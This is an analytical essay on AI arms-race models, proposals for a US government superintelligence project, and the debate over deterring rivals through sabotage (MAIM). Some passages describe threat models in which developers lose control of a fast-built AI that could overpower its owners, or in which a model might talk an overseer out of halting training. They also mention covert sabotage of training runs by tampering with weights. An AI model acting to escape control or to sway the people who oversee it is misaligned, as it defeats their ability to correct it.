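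So the effect of letting rivals see each other's progress depends on how predictable the research is, which can change. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons. By 1942, Emery-Xu and colleagues write, the Americans could forecast fairly accurately how long the work would take. Levin and Maas expect a similar change with AI, and write that states' interest in openness and cooperation may fade rather suddenly once they see a clear route to AGI. In the model with luck, this is also when hiding capabilities from rivals is most likely to reduce the danger, though hiding them would still weaken every check that the model leaves out.

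Frontier AI is hard to place on this scale. Adding compute has improved models fairly reliably, which suggests high decisiveness, but nobody knows how large a lead would settle the race or whether anything would.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with examples from the Cold War. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this belief with boasts he knew were false. The United States built missiles in a hurry, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Better information might have prevented that rush. In 1957, however, information had the opposite effect. The United States sped up its satellite programme after Sputnik showed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead. These examples make both effects plausible, but they are a weak test of the model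 because they mostly show how fast states worked and provide little evidence about the precautions they gave up.

The paper also drops the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter. If every competitor runs dangerous tests, a loser can cause a disaster too. Each side then gets only part of the benefit of its own caution, and the risk rises in most of the paper's cases. This version seems closer to frontier AI, where several companies train and use models of similar ability.

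Some evidence suggests that people behave like the model's weak teams. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who were behind in a simplified race were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Their choices also depended on what their opponent had just done. Playing a game is very different from running an AI company, but the second result points to a gap in the 2013 model, where teams choose only once and cannot respond to each other.

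### Letting rivals respond

In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the economists Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that keep advancing until each decides to stop for good. Each step raises a firm's profits by some percentage but adds a chance of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Past a certain point, the added risk outweighs the gain even for a firm whose rival has stopped. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond this point, because each knows that if it stops, the other will too.

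This fails when detection is slow, because a firm that stopped would fall behind for too long before its rival noticed. It can then be rational for both to race until disaster strikes. Faster detection can also backfire if each firm suspects that the other might never stop. It reduces the downside of waiting for proof, so when trust is moderate, firms may wait when they would otherwise have stopped at once. If detection becomes faster still, stopping at once becomes rational again.

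In a second model, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let firms slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, *g*, which is a fraction of the fastest speed at which firms can develop AI. A disaster is possible only while the most advanced AI is ahead of safety research. Each firm's profits grow at rate α as its own AI improves and shrink at rate β as its rival's does. The outcome depends on how the risk from racing compares with two thresholds:

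- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), firms that start level cannot sustain a permanent slowdown.
- Between this and (1 − *g*)α, they may either race or keep pace with safety research, depending on what each expects of the other.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, racing regardless of the other firm is no longer an equilibrium, but keeping pace still is.

In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is a half, which puts the thresholds at 0.5 and 1. The risk is 0.9, between them. Two firms that start level would each earn 0.4, in units of their starting profit, if both kept pace with safety research, and about 0.345 if both raced. But a leader that slowed down for a while against a rival that always races would earn only about 0.340. The risk is therefore high enough for both firms to prefer a joint slowdown, but too low for either to slow down if it expects the other to keep racing. If safety research moved at 90% of the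 top development speed, the thresholds would fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so a much smaller risk would be enough to make the firms slow down.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that firms can hide new models for a fixed period before releasing them. A firm can race in secret, and its rival finds out too late to close the gap. If safety research moves at half the top development speed, a firm that hides its work for six months gains a lead worth three months of development at full speed. At moderate levels of risk, a joint slowdown can last only if the hiding period is short enough. Outside evaluators who report on a firm's unreleased models would shorten this period, and Fudenberg and Koh give METR as an example.

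Here it helps when rivals know more about each other. A team that chooses only once can use that knowledge only to decide how far to cut precautions, but a firm that keeps watching can slow down when its rival does and speed up if its rival cheats. This result assumes that both firms agree on the size of the risk. If one firm thinks the danger is much smaller than the other does, it might treat the other's slowdown as a chance to pull ahead.

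Models of races between countries also depend heavily on the choices they allow. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that if hostility is moderate or the country behind is not very capable, that country won't use a risky technology unless it catches up. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a country can either join a moratorium, with a safety level of 1, or race at a safety level of 0.85. It can't reduce precautions gradually, so racing means accepting a 15% risk from the start. This restriction probably makes it easier to reach the paper's conclusion that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

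*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes, as Fudenberg and Koh do, that safety knowledge improves over time at a rate neither side can influence. This assumption rules out one of the better arguments for a public programme, which is that a government could pay for safety research and give the results to everyone.

### Fewer competitors

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also examines how the number of firms affects the danger. In its model, the industry has a fixed pool of resources, and each firm divides its share between speed and safety. When more firms share the pool, more of it goes into speed, and AGI is more likely to be disastrous. Beyond a critical number of firms, they all race even though each expects reaching AGI to leave it worse off. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can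 raise or lower the danger, depending on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers can help in some circumstances, and so can a public project that enters the race and behaves cautiously. These would be very different national projects, since the second would leave the private companies in business. The argument about splitting resources also depends on the total staying the same. A government that merged the companies and then added $100 billion a year would change both the number of competitors and the total resources.

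Some reasons to hurry would also remain after a merger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the pressure to race into impatience, the risk that one developer imposes on others, and the contest for the prize. A merger ends the contest between the companies involved, but its leaders could still be impatient or care too little about the harm to everyone else. In the 2013 model, the lone team is perfectly safe only because it gains nothing by finishing early.

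## The 2024 proposals for a US government superintelligence project

The Americans who proposed a government AI project in 2024 wanted it to beat China, so it would have been racing a rival, unlike the unhurried lone team in the 2013 model. The best-known case for one is *The Project*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness*, which he published in June, two months after OpenAI fired him. A congressional commission also recommended one in November. In April 2025 Gladstone AI, a firm that advises on AI security, published a study of what such a project would need.

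### A forecast and a recommendation

Aschenbrenner's argument runs as follows:

1. By 2027 or 2028, AI will be able to do the work of software engineers and many other office workers. Superintelligence will follow by about 2030.
2. Superintelligence will decide military power. A lead of months could settle a war, and by the early 2030s the whole American arsenal will probably be obsolete.
3. Start-ups cannot stop a determined state from stealing their models and methods. They also lack a trustworthy chain of command and, while they compete, a reason to slow down when a model looks dangerous.
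4. Once officials understand this, they will refuse to leave the work to private companies.
5. The government will therefore take charge in some form, and the project will be under way between late 2026 and 2028.

He says his main claim is a forecast, whether or not anyone likes it. It could come true even if AI mattered less in war than he thinks, because officials would only have to believe it was important, as scientists in 1942 believed Germany was building a bomb. He also recommends that, if a government project is coming anyway, it should start a couple of years early so that officials have time to secure the laboratories and merge them before an intelligence explosion begins. That advice is good only if superintelligence is close and would decide wars.

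Aschenbrenner writes that the AI companies might work for the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or form a joint venture with the government and the big cloud providers. He allows that the Army might employ AI researchers directly, but doesn't expect it. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Congress would provide trillions of dollars and, unlike in 1942, would know what the money was for. He suggests that the Senate confirm the senior officials. The project's existence would therefore be public, though its methods and model weights would be secret.

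### What the commission asked for

Congress set up the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) in 2000 to study relations between the two countries. On 19 November 2024 the commission delivered its *2024 Report to Congress*, which all 12 members had voted to approve. The first of its 32 recommendations was that Congress fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

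The commission proposed two tools. The first was authority and funding for the government to sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. Companies that plan data centres years ahead would then depend less on each year's budget. The second was a "DX rating", the highest priority in the Pentagon's purchasing system. Suppliers must fill DX-rated orders before any others, so AI companies could get scarce equipment ahead of other buyers.

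Neither tool would merge the companies or make their work secret. Several rivals could hold contracts at once, so the commission's proposed Manhattan Project looks more like a large purchasing programme. In *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, Anna Tong of Reuters reported that the commission stressed partnerships with private companies but gave no specific investment strategies.

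The commission also left the goal unclear. It defined AGI as AI at least as good as humans in every cognitive domain that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The journalist Garrison Lovely, in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, pointed out that matching people and surpassing the best of them are different standards.

The report contained little evidence of a race. Its chapter on the subject, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, found the United States ahead in AI models, total compute and access to advanced chips. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI", but Lovely found only a handful of references to AGI in the report's 793 pages, all of them in the recommendations. He also found basic mistakes, such as calling OpenAI a model. He said the commission had published no evidence that China was racing, but he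 did not claim to know that it wasn't.

Kyle Chan later told a House committee that Chinese policymakers wanted to use AI throughout manufacturing, health care, research and government, and were not aiming for AGI. The commission's own researchers have since paid more attention to competition over such uses. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that China's open models and its strength in manufacturing reinforce each other, because open models make it cheap to use AI in factories, logistics and robotics.

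By contrast, Gladstone AI thought China's plans to spend about a quarter of a trillion dollars, adjusted for purchasing power, on infrastructure could be the first move in a national superintelligence strategy. The data centres could serve other purposes too, so the spending doesn't show whether China has such a strategy. A country might also fund a crash programme to protect a lead it already has. But the commission asked Congress to enter a race, so it needed to show that another country was already competing or soon would be.

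### Spies, sabotage and supply chains

Aschenbrenner's claim about espionage is easier to investigate than his claims about superintelligence. Harris and Harris (2025) spent 12 months investigating it, and how a national project might work, for the Gladstone study *America's Superintelligence Project*. They interviewed more than 100 specialists, including intelligence professionals, former government hackers, constitutional lawyers, data-centre builders, and researchers and executives at leading AI companies. They also visited data centres with former special forces operators to assess the security.

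They concluded that the Chinese state had almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI laboratory. Insiders had told them during an earlier investigation that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. American intelligence agencies can't lawfully spy on American companies, so the Chinese government may at times know more about OpenAI's newest work than the US government does. National security professionals said China might wait until an American laboratory was close to superintelligence, then copy what it needed, quietly sabotage the laboratory and finish the work at home.

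A government project would have some of the same weaknesses. American data centres rely on Chinese components, and a manufacturer could alter them to spy on a data centre or disable it. Most advanced AI chips come from Taiwan. Moving these supply chains to the United States would take years, so Harris and Harris want work on a secure new data centre to begin before anyone is sure it will be needed.

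Outsiders can't check the most serious findings, because the sources are mostly unnamed and the published version has long redactions whose length the Harrises randomised. People who agree to discuss bad security with a security firm may also not be typical of the industry. The public cases the study cites are real but narrower. Chinese hackers sent deceptive emails to OpenAI staff, a former Google engineer took AI trade secrets for Chinese firms, and state-backed hackers obtained a Microsoft key that opened encrypted cloud data. These cases show that China tries hard and sometimes succeeds, but none involved stealing the weights of a frontier model.

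One former OpenAI researcher told the Harrises that the company's leaders probably understood the danger but feared that better security would make them fall behind, though he stressed that he was guessing. If he is right, race pressure weakens security in the same way it weakens safety in the formal models.

Aschenbrenner thinks the need for security is enough to require a government project, but the evidence supports a weaker claim. RAND, an American think tank, found that companies may be unable to protect their model weights from a determined state without government help, as Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) notes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. The government could give that help to several private companies, and Harris and Harris recommend steps it could take without a national project. Turning AI companies into defence contractors would not guarantee security. In 2016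 a Chinese businessman, Su Bin, pleaded guilty to conspiring with hackers in China to steal military aircraft data from Boeing and other contractors.

### How the project would run

*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates how large a model a national project could train, measured by the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. Berg and Ho work with Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI. If the project received the same share of US output as the Apollo program did at its peak, it would spend about $244 billion a year. Three years of spending at that rate would buy enough chips to perform 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days.

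They also projected that if Nvidia's sales kept growing, the whole country would have the equivalent of 27 million H100s, a common Nvidia chip, enough for a training run of about 3 × 10²⁹ operations. Their overall estimate was a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, roughly 500 times the largest known in mid-2025 and 10,000 times the one that produced GPT-4. An earlier Epoch study, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, found that runs of this size would probably be possible by 2030 without a national project.

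The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho thought this was feasible because developers already planned to open 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired generation in 2027 and the government could use emergency powers to direct supplies.

Much of the gain would come from pooling chips that companies were going to buy anyway. Berg and Ho estimated that pooling alone would give the largest project four or five times as much compute and bring progress forward by about a year. Their larger figure is based on using nearly all the country's AI chips for 100 days, leaving very few to serve the companies' customers. They also warned that developers need time for trial runs before a large increase in scale, and that a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips.

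Hastings-Woodhouse considers how to make such a project safer, without saying whether anyone should start one. In her design, technical teams would have to present a "safety case", a structured, evidence-backed argument that the next step is acceptably safe, to a civilian-led board of technical experts. They would do this before training starts, after the main training, before anyone inside the project uses the model, and before the model gets any new permissions. The project could continue only if a large majority of the board agreed. Congress would give the board its authority by law.

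The teams would also report to the project's leaders every quarter, whenever a model showed a listed capability, and each time compute grew by a set amount. OpenAI's safety framework set that amount at a doubling, Anthropic's at a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at a sixfold one. The 500-fold increase that Berg and Ho envisage would trigger about nine reports at OpenAI's threshold and three at Google DeepMind's.

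If a junior engineer saw something alarming, she could stop a training run by contacting one designated person. That person would have no contact with the model, in case it had become persuasive enough to talk them out of stopping it. The engineer might have an hour to justify the pause in writing. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people, partly because a saboteur could abuse the power to stop runs. Toyota similarly lets any worker on a production line stop the line.

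Hastings-Woodhouse sees a key advantage in ending race pressure between American companies, because a single set of limits would then hold. But she thinks nobody can yet make a convincing safety case for models much more advanced than today's, so the project would probably have to pause. Congress would have to accept those pauses, even though the commission wanted it to create the programme in order to race.

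### The military premise

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of technological progress into a few years. He suggests this could produce swarms of stealthy drones that destroy a country's nuclear weapons before it can fire them. Harris and Harris also expect whoever first builds and controls superintelligence to gain a decisive advantage, which they think might be permanent.

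To succeed, an attacker would have to destroy nearly all of the other side's submarines and mobile launchers at about the same time. Suppose a country has five missile submarines at sea and its enemy has a 90% chance of finding and sinking each one. If those chances are independent, the enemy has only a 59% chance of sinking all five. The Pentagon estimated that China had about 600 nuclear warheads in 2024. An attack that destroyed 95% of them would still leave 30.

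But the chances might not be independent. A new sensor that could find one submarine would probably find others of the same type, which is a good reason to take Aschenbrenner's claim seriously. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2017 that better sensors and data processing were already making nuclear forces easier to find. AI could speed this up considerably. Still, no country could rehearse the whole attack in advance, so its leaders would have to risk their cities on an AI system's prediction that almost none of the enemy's nuclear weapons would survive.

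Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND take the possibility of a sudden "wonder weapon" seriously, but in 2025 they listed it as only one of five security problems that AGI might create. The others include gradual shifts in national power and AI that helps amateurs build weapons of mass destruction. Mitre and Predd noted that breakthroughs have rarely produced decisive weapons immediately, though the atomic bomb is one exception, and that a country's ability to adopt a technology usually matters more than inventing it first. They also warned that a policy aimed at one problem can make another worse.

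Superintelligence could be very valuable in war even if it could not disarm a nuclear power. In that case, its value could still justify a large public investment, but a country would have much less reason to accept extra risks to finish a few months early.

### How the plan could fail

Maxwell Tabarrok (2024), in *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, accepted that AGI was coming and that armed forces would need it, but denied that governments would therefore take over the industry. He argued that every tank and missile depends on electricity, but there was never a Manhattan Project for electricity. Governments also buy steel, explosives and computers from private industry and keep only the last steps of weapons production secret, so anyone can learn how to generate electricity without learning how to build a stealth bomber.

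Tabarrok thought AI might work the same way, because a general model needs tools and information before it can do a particular job. GPT-4 alone solved about 2% of the problems in a test of real software engineering, while Devin, a product that adds tools and instructions to a general model, solved at least 14%. The Pentagon could buy the general model and keep its own additions secret.

One reader who commented on the essay defended the nuclear comparison, and considered military and intelligence involvement inevitable but nationalisation only fairly plausible. The disagreement depends largely on how much work it takes to turn a model into a weapon. Aschenbrenner expects AI that can start work as easily as a new remote employee. If he is right, someone who stole the weights would have most of what they needed. If the military still had to spend years adapting the model, Tabarrok's kind of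 secrecy would protect it quite well.

Barnett and Scher list seven ways in which a US national project could fail even if the government did take charge:

1. The American lead proves too small, and China overtakes it.
2. Terrorists or hostile states obtain dangerous models.
3. The project leads to sabotage or war.
4. Progress stalls because there is too little compute, or because automating AI research brings smaller gains than expected.
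5. The developers lose control of the AI, perhaps only because they hurried.
6. The AI works but gives no decisive advantage, for example because it cannot prevent nuclear retaliation.
7. Someone uses the AI to seize power, or leaders find that the public won't accept what they planned to do with it.

The project would have to avoid all seven dangers. If it had an independent 90% chance of avoiding each one, it would succeed only 48% of the time. With an 80% chance, it would succeed 21% of the time. These percentages are only illustrative, and the dangers are connected. Taking longer to make the AI controllable would use up the American lead, while a stall in progress would at least postpone the risk of losing control.

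Some of these failures could also happen without a national project. Aschenbrenner admits that the government might not be competent to manage superintelligence and expects it to be late and clumsy. American officials were slow in 1939 too, when Fermi got just $6,000 for his research after months of waiting. But Aschenbrenner thinks leaving the job to competing start-ups would be worse. Barnett and Scher reply that governments could instead agree to halt frontier development. They accept that a national project might make a halt easier, since officials would have fewer developers to stop, and that if the project's leaders recognised the danger, they could switch to building the technology needed to enforce a halt.

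### The forecasts so far

Aschenbrenner expected AI to outdo people with doctorates at raw problem-solving by 2025 or 2026. By late 2026 this had largely come true in mathematics and coding, although METR still found that models' judgment lagged. He expected companies to train models on clusters costing more than $100 billion by 2027 or 2028, which the largest technology companies' spending plans for 2026 make plausible. He expected the intelligence explosion in 2028 or 2029. METR has found faster progress at Anthropic, which fits the direction of this forecast but not yet its scale.

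Leopold Aschenbrenner thought that US officials would start asking around 2026 or 2027 whether the country needed a Manhattan Project for AGI. Within six months of the publication of his essay, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended one. In February 2025, Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* described broad support in both parties for outcompeting China, at a time when neither Congress nor the Trump administration planned much regulation of AI.

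The government takeover has been slower to arrive. In late November 2026 the leading companies had not merged, and OpenAI and Anthropic were still selling competing models. Berg and Ho's estimate for the end of 2027 depended on pooling the country's chips, so a merger would have to happen within months to leave time for trial runs and 100 days of training. Aschenbrenner allowed until 2028 for the project to begin.

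## The reply that such a project would provoke sabotage or war

An American superintelligence project would take years, and China could act before it was finished. If China's leaders believed, as Aschenbrenner does, that the winner could disarm a nuclear power, they would have a strong reason to stop the project. Two papers based on this argument appeared within a few months of the commission's call for a Manhattan Project. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes using the threat of sabotage as a deterrent, and *The Manhattan Trap* proposes that both countries agree not to race.

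Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warned that treating the AI race like the Manhattan Project could backfire, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a 'Manhattan Project'*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang at the time ran Scale AI, which supplies AI companies with training data.

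### A bid for sole control

Hendrycks and colleagues think China would discover and oppose an American attempt to get superintelligence first, and alone. Satellites could easily spot a compound big enough for the work, and missiles could reach it. China would act if the United States were preparing to dictate terms, or if American engineers risked losing control of an AI that could endanger China too. In one of their scenarios, the project outpaces China and keeps control of its AI but never reaches superintelligence. China still treats the attempt as a severe escalation, leaving the United States in a crisis without the weapon it sought.

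They expect a standoff that they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which a state that makes an aggressive bid for sole control can expect its rivals to sabotage it. The attacks could escalate in steps:

1. Spies watch the project to learn how close it is.
2. Insiders or hackers covertly spoil the work, for example by tampering with model weights or making a training run turn out badly. The precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010.
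3. Hackers attack openly, going after the cooling systems of data centres or the power stations that supply them.
4. Missiles or bombs hit the data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think this would probably be unnecessary.
5. The attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI, or moves towards a wider war.

A government could try to protect its data centres by burying them. Hendrycks and colleagues say this could take three to five times as long as building above ground and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. Rivals could also sabotage the site during construction.

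They argue that the standoff would be safer if states kept data centres away from cities, told each other what would provoke a response, and made their projects easier to inspect. They deny calling for attacks. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, still found it unclear whether the paper predicts MAIM or recommends it. An anonymous commenter on their essay replies that it does both. The commenter writes that states can already cripple each other's projects and should preserve that ability as technology changes, perhaps by keeping their chips in a few places. MAIM therefore suits a few large, visible projects. It would work badly against a secret project, and perhaps also against a dozen companies training models at scattered sites.

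### Chips, theft and competition

The threat of sabotage might restrain states, but not terrorists, who have no giant data centres to lose. To keep advanced AI from terrorists, Hendrycks and colleagues propose nonproliferation, modelled on the controls on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Governments would track advanced AI chips much as they track enriched uranium, by licensing exports and requiring chips that can report their location or shut down if they are somewhere unauthorised. Companies would guard their model weights more closely and build models that refuse to help with weapons.

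The remaining part of the strategy is competitiveness. Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States to make more of its own AI chips, depend less on Taiwan, secure its supply of drones, and make immigration easier for AI scientists. None of this needs a national project, and Wildeford and Delaney support many of these measures while doubting that MAIM would work. But a country that builds up its chips and talent to compete may look to outsiders much like one preparing a bid for dominance.

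### Seeing a rival's progress

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that chips and data centres are fairly easy to see, but new algorithms, which may matter as much, are not. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. Arnold also imagines the opposite mistake, in which American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud service.

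Even good spies would raise many false alarms if real bids for dominance are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 out of 100 large AI projects are such bids, and that spies correctly flag 90% of those five but also wrongly flag 10% of the other 95. They would raise about 14 alarms, and more than nine would be false.

Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that nobody can count AI the way analysts once counted planes and missiles, and that tests of its capabilities are often wrong. Two countries could therefore go to war with each expecting to win. One of them might not know that the other had already hacked its systems. Even with access inside Anthropic, METR needed weeks to estimate the company's rate of progress, and a foreign intelligence service would have only what its hackers and informants could get.

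If Harris and Harris are right about how deeply Chinese spies have penetrated American laboratories, China can see much of the work done there. But spying good enough to show how far OpenAI has got would also help China catch up. The commenter who defended MAIM counts stealing weights as a kind of sabotage, since it narrows the gap between the two states. Theft may be the least violent kind, but it gives a dangerous model to one more owner, which the nonproliferation measures are supposed to prevent.

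### Deciding when to attack

Wildeford and Delaney see no equivalent in AI to the unmistakable signal of a nuclear launch, because a country can advance by small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that there is at least one usable red line, fully autonomous AI research in which a large fleet of AI systems engineers the next generation. They call this an intelligence recursion. They add that a deterrent can work without a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be.

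METR's findings at Anthropic, where AI already speeds up research that people still direct, make that line look harder to use. A company could hand AI one more task each month without any obvious point at which the AI stopped assisting people and began working autonomously. A rival might be too late if it waited for people to leave the process altogether, but if it acted now, it would be attacking a commercial software company for speeding up its research. This also makes cyberattacks a poor comparison, because leaders responding to a blackout can see the damage, whereas here they would be acting on a forecast.

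Hendrycks and Khoja also answer David Abecassis, a critic who thinks a recursion could finish in days or weeks. They reply that most projections range from months to years, and that states could agree on earlier lines if necessary. An earlier line would give more warning, but it would also cover more ordinary research.

### What sabotage would achieve

Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to delay destabilising projects for some years, until states have more reliable ways to check on each other. Whether sabotage could delay a project that long depends on what it destroys. Wildeford and Delaney point out that owners can rebuild data centres and move training elsewhere. The engineers' knowledge and copies of the weights would probably survive. Hendrycks and Khoja say a powerful state could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. That might work better than bombing a single site,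 but it would disrupt many businesses unconnected to the project, possibly including some in the attacking state.

Attacks on nuclear programmes have a mixed record. Within months, Iran replaced the centrifuges that Stuxnet wrecked. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein put far more money and people into a secret programme. A government that lost a visible AI project to bombs might likewise start again somewhere harder to find, and its rivals would then have less warning.

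Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whose criticism Hendrycks and Khoja discuss, doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. They argue that a state would lose roughly as much by stopping its project as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well carry on and hope to avoid sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still be useful because it could steer a determined state away from the riskiest methods, and protecting the project would use up money and time. This is a sensible reply, though slowing a race achieves less than deterring one.

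The United States might also retaliate against sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney note that American nuclear policy in 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so Chinese leaders might prefer to risk American domination. Suppose they see a 10% chance that an American project will lead to that domination, and think a cyberattack would halve it. If they consider nuclear war equally bad, the attack makes sense only if it adds less than five percentage points to the risk of war. These numbers are invented, but Chinese leaders would have to make similar estimates, and American officials would have to guess what those estimates were.

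The United States could also refuse to accept mutual vulnerability. It could threaten massive retaliation for any attack, harden its data centres and hide its progress. Wildeford and Delaney call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear rules.

*The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* objects that MAIM never settles into a Nash equilibrium and so invites miscalculation. Taken literally, the claim about equilibrium is too strong, because every game with a finite number of players and choices has at least one equilibrium if players may choose at random. The real worry is that the equilibrium might include frequent attacks.

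Hendrycks and Khoja blame most of these dangers on the race itself. They argue that states would want to stop a project that threatened their survival even if nobody had proposed MAIM, and that agreed steps would give them something to try before war. Russia, whose AI industry is weak, might even prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals or stealing their best models. Hendrycks and Khoja are probably right about the motive, but agreed steps would keep the peace only if each side could tell what the other was building, and critics doubt that they could.

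### How the case for racing undermines itself

People who want a race already believe that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. *The Manhattan Trap* starts from these two beliefs. Katzke and Futerman don't defend either one, but argue that anyone who holds both should be afraid of racing.

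Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for an American project to avoid a serious risk of war. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have nobody to race. The United States might hide its progress, which they consider unlikely given the construction, energy and people involved. Or China might expect to win, which would mean a race so close that nobody had time for safety. Better security would not remove the risk of war, because China would have more reason to attack if it could no longer keep up by spying. In a war game they cite, players who fell behind regularly went to war with the leader.

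The same beliefs make losing control of the AI more likely. A decisive lead requires extremely fast progress, which would leave engineers little time to check whether their methods of control still work. The consequences would also be worse, since an AI that could defeat every foreign army could also defeat its owner's. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is overall.

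If the United States won and kept control, the few people in charge of the AI would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens that the country had over its enemies, which would make a coup much easier. Katzke and Futerman suggest that the AI would need principles that override its operators' orders, much as soldiers should refuse illegal ones. A rushed, secret project would leave little time to debate those principles. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner's argument, because he wants America to win for the sake of liberal democracy.

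### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

People who think a race is inevitable may be picturing a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. The numbers below are illustrative, with the American payoff first in each pair.

| Prisoner's dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
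| **US races** | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 12 by racing and 10 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better in both cases, and China faces the same choice, so both race and each gets 1.

Katzke and Futerman think winning would be worth far less than this, because a race could bring war, loss of control or the end of democracy. Their own illustrative numbers give a country that races alone a payoff of only 2:

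| Trust dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now each country does best by matching the other, which makes this a trust dilemma with two Nash equilibria, one where both hold back and one where both race. Suppose the United States thinks China will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so holding back is better if *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could be good enough even if it is far from perfect.

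That low threshold depends heavily on the 0 in the table, which makes holding back while China races only one point worse than racing too. A government might consider being dominated by a rival much worse than joining a race it could still win. If that outcome scores −90 instead of 0, the United States needs to be 92% sure that China will hold back too. Katzke and Futerman could reply that a race is nearly as bad as submission, but the threshold would then depend on how dangerous leaders think the race is.

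Verification can help even in the prisoner's dilemma. Go back to the first table, and suppose inspectors have a probability *q* of catching a secret project early enough for the other country to start racing too. A cheat then gets 1 if the inspectors catch it and 12 if they don't, or 12 − 11*q* on average. Once *q* is above 2/11, or about 18%, cheating a country that keeps its word pays less than holding back. The game has become a trust dilemma, and better inspections reduce how much trust each country needs:

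| Chance of catching a secret project | Average payoff from cheating | How sure a country must be that the other will hold back |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 | No level of trust is enough |
| 20% | 9.8 | 80% |
| 25% | 9.25 | 50% |
| 50% | 6.5 | 12.5% |

Inspections thorough enough to prove compliance can also expose other military secrets, a risk the table leaves out. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, two political scientists whom Katzke and Futerman cite, argue that this is the main reason arms control is rare. Katzke and Futerman accept that it rules out a treaty on AI in general, since the same models have military and civilian uses. They are more hopeful about a treaty on superintelligence, because a project to build it would need the very largest data centres and nothing in the economy would depend on its product yet. States could also train such models well away from the machines that run their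 military AI, so inspectors would learn less about the armed forces.

### Nothing distinct to give up

Katzke and Futerman's plan would be hard to carry out because so much AI development is commercial. Companies use large data centres to serve customers as well as to train models, and each new model is somewhat better than the last. Companies can therefore get closer to superintelligence without any government starting a project. A treaty would have to define which commercial training runs were too advanced, and it might keep valuable products off the market. Katzke and Futerman admit in a footnote that control would also become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less compute.

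Opponents of a national project have a good answer if progress stays gradual. Rivals could then keep up, so nobody would gain a decisive advantage or need to race. Wildeford and Delaney describe the years from 2022 to 2025 in much this way, with China only about six months behind. Answering would be harder if progress looked ordinary for years and then sped up inside a company as AI took over the research. By the time governments could see a project worth renouncing, they might have only weeks or months to negotiate.

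A rival might also race regardless. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States is about to build superintelligence, and its leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of it. If they stop, they see a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence and then either lose control of it or dominate the world. A government that cares mainly about its own survival will go ahead, because that is the smaller risk. A treaty would change this only if American leaders trusted it enough to put the risk from China below 10%.

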